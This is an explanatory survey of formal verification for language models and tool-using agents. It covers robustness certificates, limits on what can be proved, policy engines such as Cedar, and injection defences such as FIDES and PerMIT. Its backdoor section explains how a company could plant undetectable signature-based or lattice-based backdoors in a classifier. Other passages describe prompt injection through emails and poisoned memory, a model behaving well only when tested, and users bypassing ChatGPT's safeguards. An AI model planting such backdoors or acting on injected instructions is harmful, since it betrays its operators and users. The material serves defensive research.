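A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and passes the embeddings through a stack of layers. Nearly all current models are transformers, whose layers contain attention heads. For each token, a head computes weights for the tokens it can access. The weights add up to 1, and the head uses them to average information from those tokens. After the last layer, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming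 next. It picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

### Small changes to one prompt

For a language model, local robustness usually means that a decision stays the same if each number in the prompt's embeddings changes by at most ε. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) also covers finding the largest ε at which a model remains robust.

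Attention makes the bounds harder to compute. Suppose a verifier has calculated that a head's weight on token A is between 0.45 and 0.7, on token B between 0.2 and 0.5, and on token C between 0.15 and 0.35. Taken separately, these ranges allow B to have more weight than A. But the weights add up to 1, so B can have at most 1 − 0.45 − 0.15 = 0.4, and A always has the most weight.

In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) present a verifier that tracks this constraint. The largest model they tried was GPT-2 medium, with 355 million parameters. They certified 41.1 percent of cases, at about 45 minutes per sample. An automated search found no counterexample in 90.9 percent of cases, so about half of all cases had neither a proof nor a counterexample.

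Zhang and colleagues call all their results sound, but those that span several layers rely on an estimate. They sample the error of their approximation and multiply it by a safety factor of up to 2. On a small test model, the error bound they could prove was at least 75 times as large as the sampled estimate. They looked for counterexamples to their certificates in 450 cases and found none, which is good evidence but not a proof.

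The certified changes are also too small to turn one word into another. By the researchers' own calibration, an ε of 0.001 to 0.002 is only 3 to 7 percent of the distance to the nearest different token. The certificate covers infinitely many embeddings, but only one of them corresponds to text that somebody could type.

### Randomized smoothing

Another method works for much larger networks because it doesn't depend on their internal structure. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) turn any image classifier into a "smoothed" one. The smoothed classifier adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the original classifier on each copy and returns the most common answer.

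Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, pA a lower bound on the probability of the most common answer, and pB an upper bound on the probability of any other. Cohen and colleagues proved that the smoothed classifier's answer stays the same for every change to the image smaller than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below with probability p, and R is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, then Φ⁻¹(pA) is about 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(pB) about −2.33, so R ≈ 0.25 × 4.65 ≈ 1.16.

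The noisy copies form a cloud around the image, and the classifier answers A on 99 percent of it. In the worst case, the other 1 percent all lies in the direction the attacker moves the image, behind a flat boundary 2.33 standard deviations away. As the attacker changes the image, the cloud moves towards that boundary. A keeps its majority until half the cloud has crossed, which happens when the attacker has moved the image by 2.33 × 0.5 ≈ 1.16.

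The formula is proved, but a certificate for a particular image is statistical, because nobody can calculate pA exactly for a large network. Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of the image, with at most a 0.1 percent chance of certifying a radius that was too large. Someone who certified 1,000 images this way could expect up to one wrong certificate. Sampling also limits the radius, because pA could be slightly below 1 even if all 100,000 copies get the same answer. With σ = 0.5, the method cannot certify a radius above about 1.9.

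The certificate also applies only to the smoothed classifier, so a developer who ships the original network gets no guarantee. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, one smoothed classifier classified 67 percent of unaltered images correctly. Its answer was both correct and certified at a radius of 0.5 for 49 percent of images. Certifying an image took 110 seconds. A prediction from only 100 copies took 0.15 seconds, but the classifier sometimes gave no answer.

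### One prompt and all its possible answers

Researchers have adapted sampling and smoothing to language models by altering tokens or embeddings. A language model usually picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, so one prompt can lead to many answers, and a tester who samples a few hundred may miss one that appears once in 10,000. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) aims to avoid this sampling error by bounding the total probability of acceptable answers to a given prompt. The method needs an oracle, a program that reads a finished answer and accepts or rejects it.

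The method builds a tree of possible answers. One run of the model gives the probability of every possible first token, and another gives the probability of every token that could follow a particular first token, such as "Sorry". The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities along its branch. The method always extends the most probable branch that it has not yet accepted or rejected. Suppose the accepted answers have a total probability of 0.55, the rejected ones 0.25 and the undecided branches 0.20. The probability of an acceptable answer must then lie between 0.55 and 0.75. If the developer requires at least 0.9, the model has already failed on this prompt.

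Wadhwa and colleagues applied the method to five models with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters, checking for leaked private data, insecure code and toxic text. They proved up to 7.6 times as many prompts risky as a sampling-based verifier did with the same budget. They also sampled randomly from a set of adversarial prompts and found, with 95 percent confidence, that for every model and task at least 42 percent of the set was risky. As of 2026, 70 billion parameters appears to be the largest size of language model with any guarantee of this kind.

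Proving a prompt safe takes more work than proving it risky. If the most likely token has a probability of 0.9 at every step, the most likely 100-token answer has a probability of 0.9^100, or about 0.00003. Reaching a total probability of 0.9 would then take at least 34,000 accepted answers. Proving the same prompt risky requires rejected answers with a total probability of just over 0.1.

### Proofs that use a network's inner workings

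Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained network arrives at its answers. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses it to shorten proofs. The researchers trained 151 transformers, each with one layer, one attention head and about 8,300 parameters, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. A computer can try all 64^4, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. This gives the exact accuracy, on average 99.92 percent, and takes about 2^47 arithmetic operations per model.

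The researchers then worked out how the models do it. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number just below it, and copies what it attends to. Because the head takes an average, its result for the input 5, 12, 40, 9 lies between its results for simpler inputs, in which only 5s or only 12s accompany the 40 and the final 9. If the model gives the right answer for all the simpler inputs, it does so for the mixture too, so the proof only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers. This takes about 2^25 operations, four million times fewer than checking every input, and guarantees an average accuracy of at least 95.3 percent.

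Shorter proofs rely more on the explanation and guarantee less. At around 2^21 operations, the best bound was 70 percent, and several were below 35 percent. Gross and colleagues attribute this to small errors that have no known structure. For example, suppose an explanation leaves out 100 small effects, each of which could shift an output by up to 0.1 in either direction. If the effects are independent, they mostly cancel and typically add up to 1 or less, but a proof has to assume the worst case, a total of 10. The researchers suspect that large networks often have no short explanation of why such errors cancel, and suggest accepting arguments about typical cases instead. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes how these proofs can also be used to grade explanations, since a better explanation of a network should give a shorter proof or a tighter bound.

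*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) presents a way to prove properties of circuits, the parts of a network that supposedly produce some behaviour. Researchers usually find a circuit by removing components for as long as the output on sample inputs barely changes. Hadad and colleagues join the circuit and the full network into one network with a shared input, then use α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2025 competition, to prove that the two outputs stay close for every input within a set distance. On four image datasets, all the circuits they found this way passed, compared with 9.5 to 46.5 percent of circuits found by sampling. The proved circuits were only slightly larger, but each took 3 to 50 minutes to find instead of less than a second. The experiments did not include language models.

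Zhang and colleagues did something similar for GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters. Earlier researchers had identified two heads in its first layer that attend to repeated words. Zhang and colleagues proved that very small changes to the embeddings would not alter one head's main target in any of the 60 test sentences. For the other head, they could prove this for only one sentence. These first-layer proofs do not need the sampled error estimate.

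The guarantees for language models become narrower as the models get larger:

| What the guarantee says | Largest model | Inputs covered | Tightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model finds the largest of four numbers | 8,300 parameters | All 16.8 million | At least 95.3%; the true figure is 99.9% |
| Small changes do not alter the result | 355 million parameters | One prompt's embeddings and their close surroundings | 41.1% certified; at most 90.9% could be |
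| An acceptable answer has at least, or at most, a certain probability | 70 billion parameters | One prompt | Improves with computing time |

Three separate obstacles prevent broader guarantees: the size of the problem, the lack of a specification and, for some systems, undecidability. More computing power would help only with size.

### The number of prompts

*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a sound verifier that can only query a model must try every prompt in the worst case. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^1,000, or 10^5,000, possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. A computer that had tried a billion billion prompts a second since the Big Bang would have tried fewer than 10^36.

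A verifier that reads the weights can cover many inputs at once, as the ACAS Xu proofs do, but its bounds tend to get looser with every layer. One approach calculates a limit on how much a change in the input can grow by the time it reaches the output. If each of 50 layers could double a change, the limit for the whole model would be 2^50, or about 10^15, which is too large to be useful. Developers could train models to have tighter limits, but *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* argues that this would stop attention heads from focusing sharply on one token, which some tasks require. It recommends proofs about sets of prompts that can be described compactly, such as all those that follow a particular grammar.

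### Why honesty and intent resist specification

There is no agreed formula that picks out the honest or harmless answers among all sequences of tokens. Whether the sentence "The meeting is on Tuesday" is true depends on a calendar outside the model, and whether it is honest also depends on what the speaker believes. Someone who wrongly believes that the meeting is on Tuesday is mistaken, and someone who knows that it is on Wednesday is lying, but a formula about words alone cannot distinguish them because they say the same thing.

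To specify honesty for a language model, researchers would have to say which numbers inside it amount to a particular belief and show that those numbers play the same role in other conversations. This is much harder than explaining how a network finds the largest of four numbers, and even that explanation left errors that weakened the proofs.

Intent is even harder, because it concerns what a model would do in other circumstances. A model that behaves well only because it is being tested can produce the same transcript as one that would behave well anyway. The specification would have to include the circumstances in which the two models behave differently, and testers may not think of some of these or be able to set them up.

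Whether an answer causes harm depends on who reads it. A list of household chemicals that produce toxic gas when mixed can prevent an accident or help someone cause one. Proving anything about harm in the physical world also requires a model of that world, and building one is a separate problem.

Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that harmfulness has no complete formal specification, so they prove that answers pass a particular check. This check, called an oracle, can be a text search or another AI model. If a toxicity classifier fails to recognise an insult, answers can be proved to pass the check and still contain that insult. Some narrower properties can be specified exactly, such as "the answer never contains this password", although a model could satisfy that specification and still reveal the password backwards.

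### What Rice's theorem rules out

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, argues that nobody can formally certify that an AI system is aligned, meaning that it meets its stated objective on every possible input. Part of the argument uses a theorem that the mathematician Henry Rice published in 1953. It has four premises:

1. The programs to be verified include everything that a computer with unlimited memory and time could run.
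2. The property depends only on what a program outputs for each input, and not on how the program works.
3. Some programs have the property and others do not.
4. The verifier must always finish and must give the right answer for every program.

The theorem is that no verifier can meet all these conditions. Suppose a verifier could always tell whether a program will ever print a certain password. For any program Q, we can write a new program that runs Q silently and prints the password if and only if Q finishes. By checking the new program, the verifier could tell whether Q finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do this for every program.

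Rice's theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but it still allows proofs about individual programs, such as the seL4 kernel. Programmers can write code that is easy to verify, and a sound verifier can return "unknown" when it cannot decide.

A language model on its own does not satisfy the first premise. It has fixed weights, a maximum prompt length and limited numerical precision, so it is finite. In principle, a computer could run it on every prompt and check every possible answer up to the maximum length. Any property that a program can check is therefore decidable for this model, though with 10^5,000 prompts nobody could carry out the check. Agarwal concedes that Rice's theorem does not apply to deployed language models of this kind.

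The second premise may also fail for honesty and intent if these properties depend on what happens inside the model. Rice's theorem would then not apply to them directly, but they would be no easier to prove.

However, a model that can write notes to outside storage and read them back can serve as the control unit of a general computer. If its storage and running time are unlimited, the first premise can hold, and no verifier can answer every question about every such system. Real storage is finite, and capping the number of steps makes these questions decidable again in principle.

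Giving a language model tools widens what a proof has to cover. A model that browses the web reads text written by strangers. If it can also run code, it can download and run a program that did not exist when the proof was written. A proof about the model's weights would not show what that program does, so engineers may do better to verify the software that decides which actions the model can take.

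### The trilemma and incompleteness papers

Agarwal also claims that no verifier of alignment can be sound, complete and tractable at once. A verifier is tractable if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size.

Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no verifier can be sound, complete and tractable for all of them unless P = NP, which most researchers doubt. A particular network may still be easy to verify, as the ACAS Xu networks now are.

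In the other half, Agarwal claims that a sound and tractable verifier cannot be complete, even if P = NP. The example is a classifier that takes a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if that number is greater than a threshold θ. The classifier counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Classifiers with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 differ only on inputs between those thresholds, so a verifier that tries a limited number of inputs could miss the difference.

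However, a verifier that reads the classifier's single parameter can just compare it with 0.05. Agarwal's proof assumes that the verifier only queries the model and never reads its weights, but α,β-CROWN and Reluplex both read them. The argument is valid for testing, but it does not establish the same limit for formal verification.

Agarwal's experiment has the same weakness. It uses a network with two inputs and 32 ReLUs, and a verifier based on interval arithmetic. The verifier could certify the network on 49 percent of the region that was supposed to be safe, but not on 64 percent or more. Since 32 ReLUs divide a plane into at most 529 pieces, and the network is linear on each, a complete verifier could check them all almost instantly. The failure comes from loose intervals, although Agarwal presents it as confirmation of the trilemma. Agarwal is still right that anyone who makes a safety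 claim should say which inputs it covers and what kind of guarantee it gives.

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, claims that AI safety verification has a limit that no amount of computing power could remove. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity because a short program can print them. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity close to a million bits. Hasan writes an AI system's input, its output and the policy it should follow as a single string x.

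When n is large enough, a sound proof system cannot prove any statement of the form "x complies with the policy and K(x) > n", where K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x. If it could, a short program could search through all proofs, find such a statement and print its x. The program must contain n, but this takes only about log n bits, so for large n the program would be shorter than n bits, which contradicts K(x) > n.

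This proof is correct, but the only difficulty is in proving that K(x) is large, which the mathematician Gregory Chaitin had already shown to be impossible beyond a certain point. A safety verifier only has to prove that x complies with the policy. For example, if the policy is that a robot's speed must stay below two metres per second, a program can check a list of a billion speeds one by one, however random the list looks.

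Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases above a certain complexity. This conclusion does not follow from the theorem and is false for the speed limit. Hasan recommends attaching a proof of compliance to each output, but if the conclusion were right, a fixed proof system could not supply all of those proofs either. The theorem concerns single outputs, so it does not limit what people can prove about a whole model.

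### Backdoors that inspectors cannot find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved a limit that matters more in practice. In its example, a bank pays a company to train a classifier for loan applications, and the company plants a backdoor. Using a secret key, the company can alter a few minor details of any application, such as the last digits of the amount, so that the classifier approves the loan.

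The company can build such a backdoor with digital signatures. Only someone with the private key can sign a message, but anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. In a simplified version, the company adds a component that checks whether certain minor digits in the application are a valid signature for the rest. If they are, the classifier reverses its decision; otherwise it works normally. A tester would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the altered classifier behaves differently from the original. If forgery is infeasible, so is finding the backdoor by testing. But an inspector who reads the classifier's code might notice the extra component.

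Goldwasser and colleagues also built a backdoor that a full inspection of the model does not reveal. It works for random Fourier features, a method that generates random waves and trains a simple classifier on top of them. The company uses the agreed training procedure and data, but draws the waves from a distribution with a hidden pattern. Someone who knows the pattern can change the classifier's answer by slightly altering the input.

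No efficient algorithm can tell this model from a clean one, even with all the weights and training data, provided that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. Nobody has proved that they are, but cryptographers rely on similar assumptions, including for ML-KEM, the key exchange verified with Aeneas. The researchers built a similar backdoor for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. It relies on the difficulty of finding a planted group of mutually connected points in a large random graph.

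These backdoors also limit proofs of robustness. Suppose a training method produces robust classifiers, and an attacker can produce backdoored versions that no efficient test can distinguish from the clean ones. A sound verifier never certifies a backdoored classifier as robust, because small changes to an input can alter the classifier's decision. If the verifier were also efficient and certified a substantial share of the clean classifiers, it would provide such a test. A sound and efficient verifier can therefore certify almost none of the clean classifiers.

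The argument applies only to training methods that allow such a backdoor. The backdoors that full inspection cannot detect are for two simple kinds of model, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether other popular training methods allow them. The signature method works with any classifier, so an auditor who can only send prompts to a language model should probably assume that a similar backdoor is possible.

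Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier trained by an untrusted party has to accept the risk of a backdoor. They show that the signature version of the backdoor can survive further training. Adding random noise, as in randomized smoothing, can disable a backdoor if the user knows how large the attacker's changes to the input are. But an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can plan for larger changes.

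The bank could also check the training instead of the finished model. It would supply the random numbers used in training and require a cryptographic proof that the company followed the agreed procedure. This suits a company that only provides computing power, but it is much harder if the bank also relies on the company's expertise to choose the procedure.

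## Tool-using agents: proving the software that limits their actions

A bank that cannot rule out a backdoor in its model can still limit what the model does. A language model only produces text, and an ordinary program has to read that text and carry out any request to send an email or move money. Engineers can prove properties of that program without proving anything about the model.

An agent works in a loop. The program around the model, called a harness, gives the model the conversation so far and a list of tools, such as one that looks up orders and one that pays refunds. The model replies with a message to the user or with a tool call, which names a tool and fills in its arguments. The harness runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and queries the model again. A policy check goes in before the tool runs:

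1. The model proposes a tool call.
2. The harness sends the call to a policy engine, along with relevant facts such as which customer has logged in.
3. The engine compares the call with the policy and returns "allow" or "deny".
4. The harness runs the tool only if the answer is "allow". Otherwise it usually gives the model the reason, so that the model can propose something else.

The check guarantees nothing unless every action passes through it, the agent cannot alter it or the facts it uses, and the policy is right. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) calls for a tamper-proof engine that agents cannot bypass, and for logs that would reveal any later tampering. Engineers can try to prove that an engine has these properties, relying on a kernel such as seL4 to keep the programs apart. This is easiest for an agent with a few fixed tools and much harder for one that can run code it has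 written, as some of the agent incidents of 2026 showed. Whether the policy is right depends on what its owner wants.

### A refund limit of $100

Suppose a shop's customer-service agent may refund at most $100 to the customer in the session. The policy allows a refund only if

customer = session customer, and 0 < amount ≤ 100

The lower limit rules out negative amounts such as −50, which are also "at most 100" and which a payment system might treat as charges. The session customer's identity has to come from the shop's login system, because otherwise the check would only compare two values from the model.

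The proof is short. The harness has one line of code that pays refunds, and it reaches that line only after the check returns "allow". The check returns "allow" only if both conditions hold, so every refund goes to the session customer and is no more than $100. This covers every possible model output. If the output is an ordinary message or unreadable, the harness pays nothing. If it is a valid refund call, it either meets the conditions or fails the check. The proof does not depend on the model's weights, so it also holds for a model that someone has tricked or backdoored.

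Suppose the agent proposes ten refunds of $100. Each one satisfies the rule, so the harness pays out $1,000. The theorem is still true, but the shop wanted to limit its total losses, and the rule only limits each payment.

To fix the policy, the engine can keep a running total, T, of the refunds it has allowed. T starts at 0. The engine allows a refund only if T + amount ≤ 100, and then adds the amount to T. "T is at most 100" is an invariant, like the one for binary search. It is true at the start, an allowed refund keeps it true, and a denied refund leaves T unchanged. The engine now allows the first $100 refund and denies the other nine.

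The shop still has to decide whether T covers a conversation, an order or a year. The engine must also check and update T in one indivisible operation, or two refunds processed at the same moment could both pass against the old total. If several agents serve the same customers, they need a shared total. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) allows for this by defining a policy as a function of the proposed step, the agent's earlier steps and the agents' shared state. It requires the function to be deterministic, because an auditor could not verify the logs if the same inputs sometimes led to different decisions.

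Some engines already keep a state. *Sapien* (2026) describes one that checks each proposed call and updates its state after each allowed call returns. It generates the policy from the user's request, so the user also has to trust that step. The policy language in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* can cap the number of calls to a tool. A cap of one would limit the shop's loss to $100, but it would also prevent the agent from paying two justified refunds of $30.

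Even the repaired policy can allow a refund that the customer does not deserve. *LedgerAgent* (2026) stores the records that tools return in a structured ledger and checks later calls against them. A shop could use such a ledger to block refunds that exceed the price paid or are for another customer's order, but no record in it would show whether the vase arrived broken.

### How many rules a program can check

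In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) reviewed 80 benchmarks of agent security and safety. They found that 85 percent had no requirement precise enough to verify. Many had no rules at all, and others required the agent to refuse anything "unsafe" but didn't define the word.

They then examined rules for three agents: an airline's customer-service agent, a voice assistant in a car and an assistant for medical records. Ordinary code could enforce 93 of the 126 relevant rules, or 74 percent. All but five of those 93 needed only simple checks, such as whether the person cancelling a ticket owns it. The 33 rules that ordinary code could not enforce concerned matters such as tone, made-up information and common sense. For example, the airline's agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, and people can disagree about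 what counts as asking.

Putting the rules in the prompt was not enough. Without checks, agents broke enforceable rules in 20 to 78 percent of tasks, with the highest rate on tasks designed to provoke violations. These are the results for ordinary tasks, with the same tools in both conditions:

| Agent and model | Tasks with a violation, without checks | Tasks completed without checks | Tasks completed with checks |
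|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car assistant, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

With the checks on, the violation rate was zero because the same code defined violations and blocked them. That result covers only the rules that Hong and colleagues implemented, which for the medical assistant were 23 of 57. Agents also completed more tasks in the experiments, which the checks did not guarantee, though the airline gains were too small to be statistically significant. Hong and colleagues suggest that agents did better because refusals came with explanations, which let them correct the mistake instead of finishing with a wrong result.

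### Cedar, a policy language with proofs

Engineers can write such rules in Cedar, an open-source policy language from Amazon Web Services. A request to Cedar has four parts: the actor, the action, the target of the action, and the context. For the refund, these would be the agent, "refund", the customer's account, and a context containing the amount and the session customer.

Cedar's developers wrote a model of the language in Lean and proved properties of that model. The engine that customers run is a separate program in Rust, and the developers test whether the two give the same answers. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains that they didn't deploy the Lean version because few programmers know Lean, it lacks useful libraries, and it compiles through C, so a bug in its compiler could create a security hole. These are sensible reasons, but they mean that the match between model and engine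 is tested rather than proved, whereas the seL4 team proved that its code matches its specification. The proofs were still useful in development, since Cedar's developers found and fixed four bugs while modelling the language and proving that its policy validator was sound.

Cedar also lets engineers prove facts about their own policies. *Cedar* (2024), the paper that introduced the language, describes a sound and complete translation of policies into logic. An engineer who tidies up a set of policies can use this translation to prove that the new set permits exactly the same requests as the old one. The new set would then still permit ten refunds of $100 if the old one did.

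Cedar does not store earlier requests, so it cannot keep the running total. Another program has to calculate T and put it in the context. *OpenKedge* (2026) passes in the current state of a system this way, so that a policy can, for example, stop an agent with a low trust score from changing something that a person edited within the past hour. The proofs about Cedar do not cover the program that supplies these facts. If that program reports the wrong total, Cedar can evaluate the policy correctly and still allow a request that it should deny.

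### Translating rules into logic

Most companies write their rules in ordinary language, so someone has to translate them into code before software can enforce them. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) use a language model to translate the rules into Cedar policies. Conventional software then checks the policies for syntax errors, contradictions and rules that have no effect. Another language model assesses whether the policies match the original text, and this assessment is the main evidence that the translation is correct.

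Mondl and colleagues, who work for the security company Sondera, replayed recorded runs of the medical-records assistant through their policies. The policies blocked 94 to 100 percent of the runs in which the assistant tried to write to a record, depending on the test condition. A policy that forbade all writing would have scored 100 percent, and the experiment did not measure whether the assistant could still do its job. Most of these runs came from ordinary tasks that were not designed to provoke violations, yet Mondl and colleagues present the blocking rate as a strong result. Some of the blocks may have been correct, since the rules required the assistant to restate the patient's identity and get confirmation before each write. They acknowledge that overly strict policies can lead developers to switch the protection off.

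Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks test a chatbot's answers against a company's policy document. A language model translates the document into logical rules, then translates each question and answer into the same terms. A solver determines whether the answer follows from the rules.

The solver's logic is exact, but the translation may not be. Suppose a shop accepts returns "within 30 days", and a customer bought a lamp 40 days ago and received it 20 days ago. The solver proves that the customer may return the lamp if the translator counts from delivery, and that the customer may not if it counts from purchase. Both proofs are valid, and only someone who knows what the shop meant can tell which translation is correct.

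A person can review the translated rules once, before the company uses them, but nobody can review the translation of every later conversation, so errors there are harder to catch. The accuracy figure for the product is Amazon's own claim. Checks on tool calls largely avoid the need to translate conversations, because a call such as "refund, 100" already has a fixed form.

### Tracking which data can influence an action

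A refund limit restricts an agent's refunds regardless of what prompted them. The source matters when an agent reads emails or web pages, because an attacker can hide instructions in them, which is called prompt injection.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft design that labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted and records who may read it. Combined data gets the stricter label. If Ann, Ben and Carol may read one file, and Ben, Carol and Dan may read another, only Ben and Carol may read a summary of both. If either file is untrusted, so is the summary.

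Labels alone would make an agent nearly useless, because everything the model wrote after reading one untrusted email would also be untrusted. FIDES therefore stores untrusted text in a variable and gives the main model only the variable's name. Suppose a user asks the agent to summarise three emails and send the summary to a manager. The main model calls the email tool and receives the name of a variable containing the emails. It then calls a separate model, which has no tools, to summarise them into another variable, and sends that variable's contents to the manager. The main model never reads the emails, so an instruction hidden in one cannot change the recipient, although it can still distort the summary. When the main model needs a fact from untrusted text, FIDES can limit the separate model's answer to yes or no.

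Costa and colleagues prove that their design can block direct flows of confidential data, but it does not block indirect ones. If an agent books a meeting only when a secret file mentions a merger, anyone who sees the booking learns something about the file. Preventing this would essentially mean forbidding any publicly visible action after the agent had read something confidential. The model also excludes leaks through timing, as seL4's did.

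With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every injection attack in AgentDojo, a standard set of tests. Under those policies, it completed 8 percent more tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16 percent more when both used OpenAI's o1. With the policies off, its extra machinery reduced the number of completed tasks by 6.3 percent.

AgentDojo may overstate how well such designs work. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) note in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan. They wrote 60 tasks that all require replanning and include helpful instructions from outsiders, such as a checkout page that asks the user to log in. None of the nine defences they compared on these tasks was both secure and useful enough to deploy. CaMeL, which turns the user's request into fixed code and tracks data flows through it, lost much of its usefulness because it relies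 heavily on the initial plan. Progent, which controls access to tools, also did much worse because it is hard to write accurate permissions for a large set of tools.

These results are compatible with those of Hong and colleagues, whose agents had a narrow job, a fixed set of tools, and rules written for that job and those tools. The less predictable the work, the harder it is to write a policy in advance that permits the actions the agent will need to take.

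### PerMIT: proofs about an agent's memory

Many agents keep notes between sessions, so an injected instruction can stay in memory for weeks before it has any effect. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, October 2026) presents a memory system with proofs about this danger. The system treats content as trusted only if the user typed it or someone confirmed it at a gate, which displays the exact value, its source and the user's original instruction. The main model cannot read other stored text and receives an opaque reference instead, as in FIDES.

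They prove two theorems. Action Integrity is that every argument reaching a sensitive tool, such as one that sends money, is either exactly what the user typed or a value that the user confirmed, character for character, for that tool. Reasoning Integrity compares two runs, ρ₁ and ρ₂, with the same user inputs, starting state, random choices and schedule, but with any difference at all in their untrusted memory:

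DT(ρ₁) = DT(ρ₂) ⟹ Beh(ρ₁) = Beh(ρ₂)

DT is the full record of what the gate displayed and the decisions made there, and Beh is everything the main model did. If the gate's record is the same in both runs, so is the model's behaviour. Hidden text can therefore influence the model only by changing that record.

The theorems assume that the software labels data by source, never alters stored text and displays values faithfully. They do not show that the user was wise to confirm a value. Once a user has confirmed an account number for a payment tool, the agent may use it with that tool later for another purpose. As with the first refund policy, something else must limit how often the agent pays or how much.

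Jiang and colleagues claim machine-checked proofs in Lean only for the core of PerMIT, which serves a single user. PerMIT also lets a community share memory, and an entry with enough confirmations becomes available to everyone without further checks. For that part they offer written proofs and simulations. One result is that a poisoned entry has at most about a 0.9 percent chance of getting through on any given attempt, if reviewers are as accurate as the calculation assumes. When the preprint appeared, readers had to request the Lean files before they could run a checker on them.

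In tests of PerMIT on four models, no attack succeeded when a language model made the decisions at the gate, but up to 10 percent succeeded when the gate accepted everything. When each model made its own gate decisions, three of the four scored higher on usefulness than they did as an undefended agent that searched its stored notes. But GPT-5.4 dropped from 99 to 79 on a 100-point scale, while the success rate of attacks on it fell from 20 percent to zero. The researchers did not test attackers who keep adapting their text to fool the gate, so the zero success rates are weaker evidence than the theorems.

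### The case for verified limits

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) reports how more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society ranked the field's needs. Permission systems for agents ranked third in importance and formal verification of security properties ninth, but neither was among the ten most cost-effective priorities. The argument for verification is that agents will soon be too numerous and too fast for people to watch, and may look for weaknesses in the systems that run them. A proof can rule out a whole class of such weaknesses, and AI-written code may make proofs practical.

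One of the proposed projects is a network that provably cannot upload more than a set amount of data. Like the limit on total refunds, this limit would hold whatever the agent intended. Gekker and colleagues accept that verification can cover only what people can define formally, and that limits must leave agents able to do useful work. They also disclose that some of them have a commercial interest. One, for example, co-founded a company that sells oversight tools for agents. Because of these interests, the research organisation RAND had independent reviewers examine the paper.

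They advise against relying on one agent to approve another's actions, because models trained on similar data are likely to make the same mistakes. This is a reason for caution about PerMIT's automated gates, especially when a model reviews its own requests. Human reviewers who face a constant stream of requests start to approve them without reading. A fixed limit such as the refund total avoids both problems for the actions it covers, because nobody has to judge each request.

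## The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal: proofs about effects on the world

Engineers can prove that a program obeys a limit on refunds without describing the customers, because the limit concerns what the program does. But many harms people fear from AI, such as a flood or an epidemic, happen outside the computer. To prove that an AI system will not cause them, researchers need a mathematical description of the part of the world it affects.

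Guaranteed Safe AI is a family of proposals for writing such descriptions and using them in proofs. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named and defined it. The paper's 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers, and Clark Barrett, who worked on Reluplex.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The framework has three components. A world model describes the effects of anything the AI system might do. A safety specification defines which of those effects are acceptable. A verifier produces evidence that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, and other people can check that evidence.

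The verifier can check one proposed action at a time, so nobody has to understand the AI's weights. In the version most often discussed, the AI submits a plan with a proof that it is safe, and a program called a gatekeeper carries out the plan only if the proof is valid. Undecidability can therefore lead the gatekeeper to reject safe plans, which makes the AI less useful but not less safe.

The hardest condition in the definition is that the world model has to cover every future effect that matters to the specification. Where the model cannot be exact, it should err toward including outcomes that could not really happen.

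Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone cannot justify enough confidence in a powerful AI system. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. The researchers compare AI with bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later helped to cut the rate to under 0.4 percent per decade.

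### Levels of assurance

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A black-box simulator | Human judges | Improvised tests |
| 2 | Machine-learned models of cause and effect, tested against human ones | Ordinary language, interpreted by an AI | Standard tests |
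| 3 | Models of cause and effect, fully audited by experts | Hand-written, for limited properties | Randomised tests based on a template |
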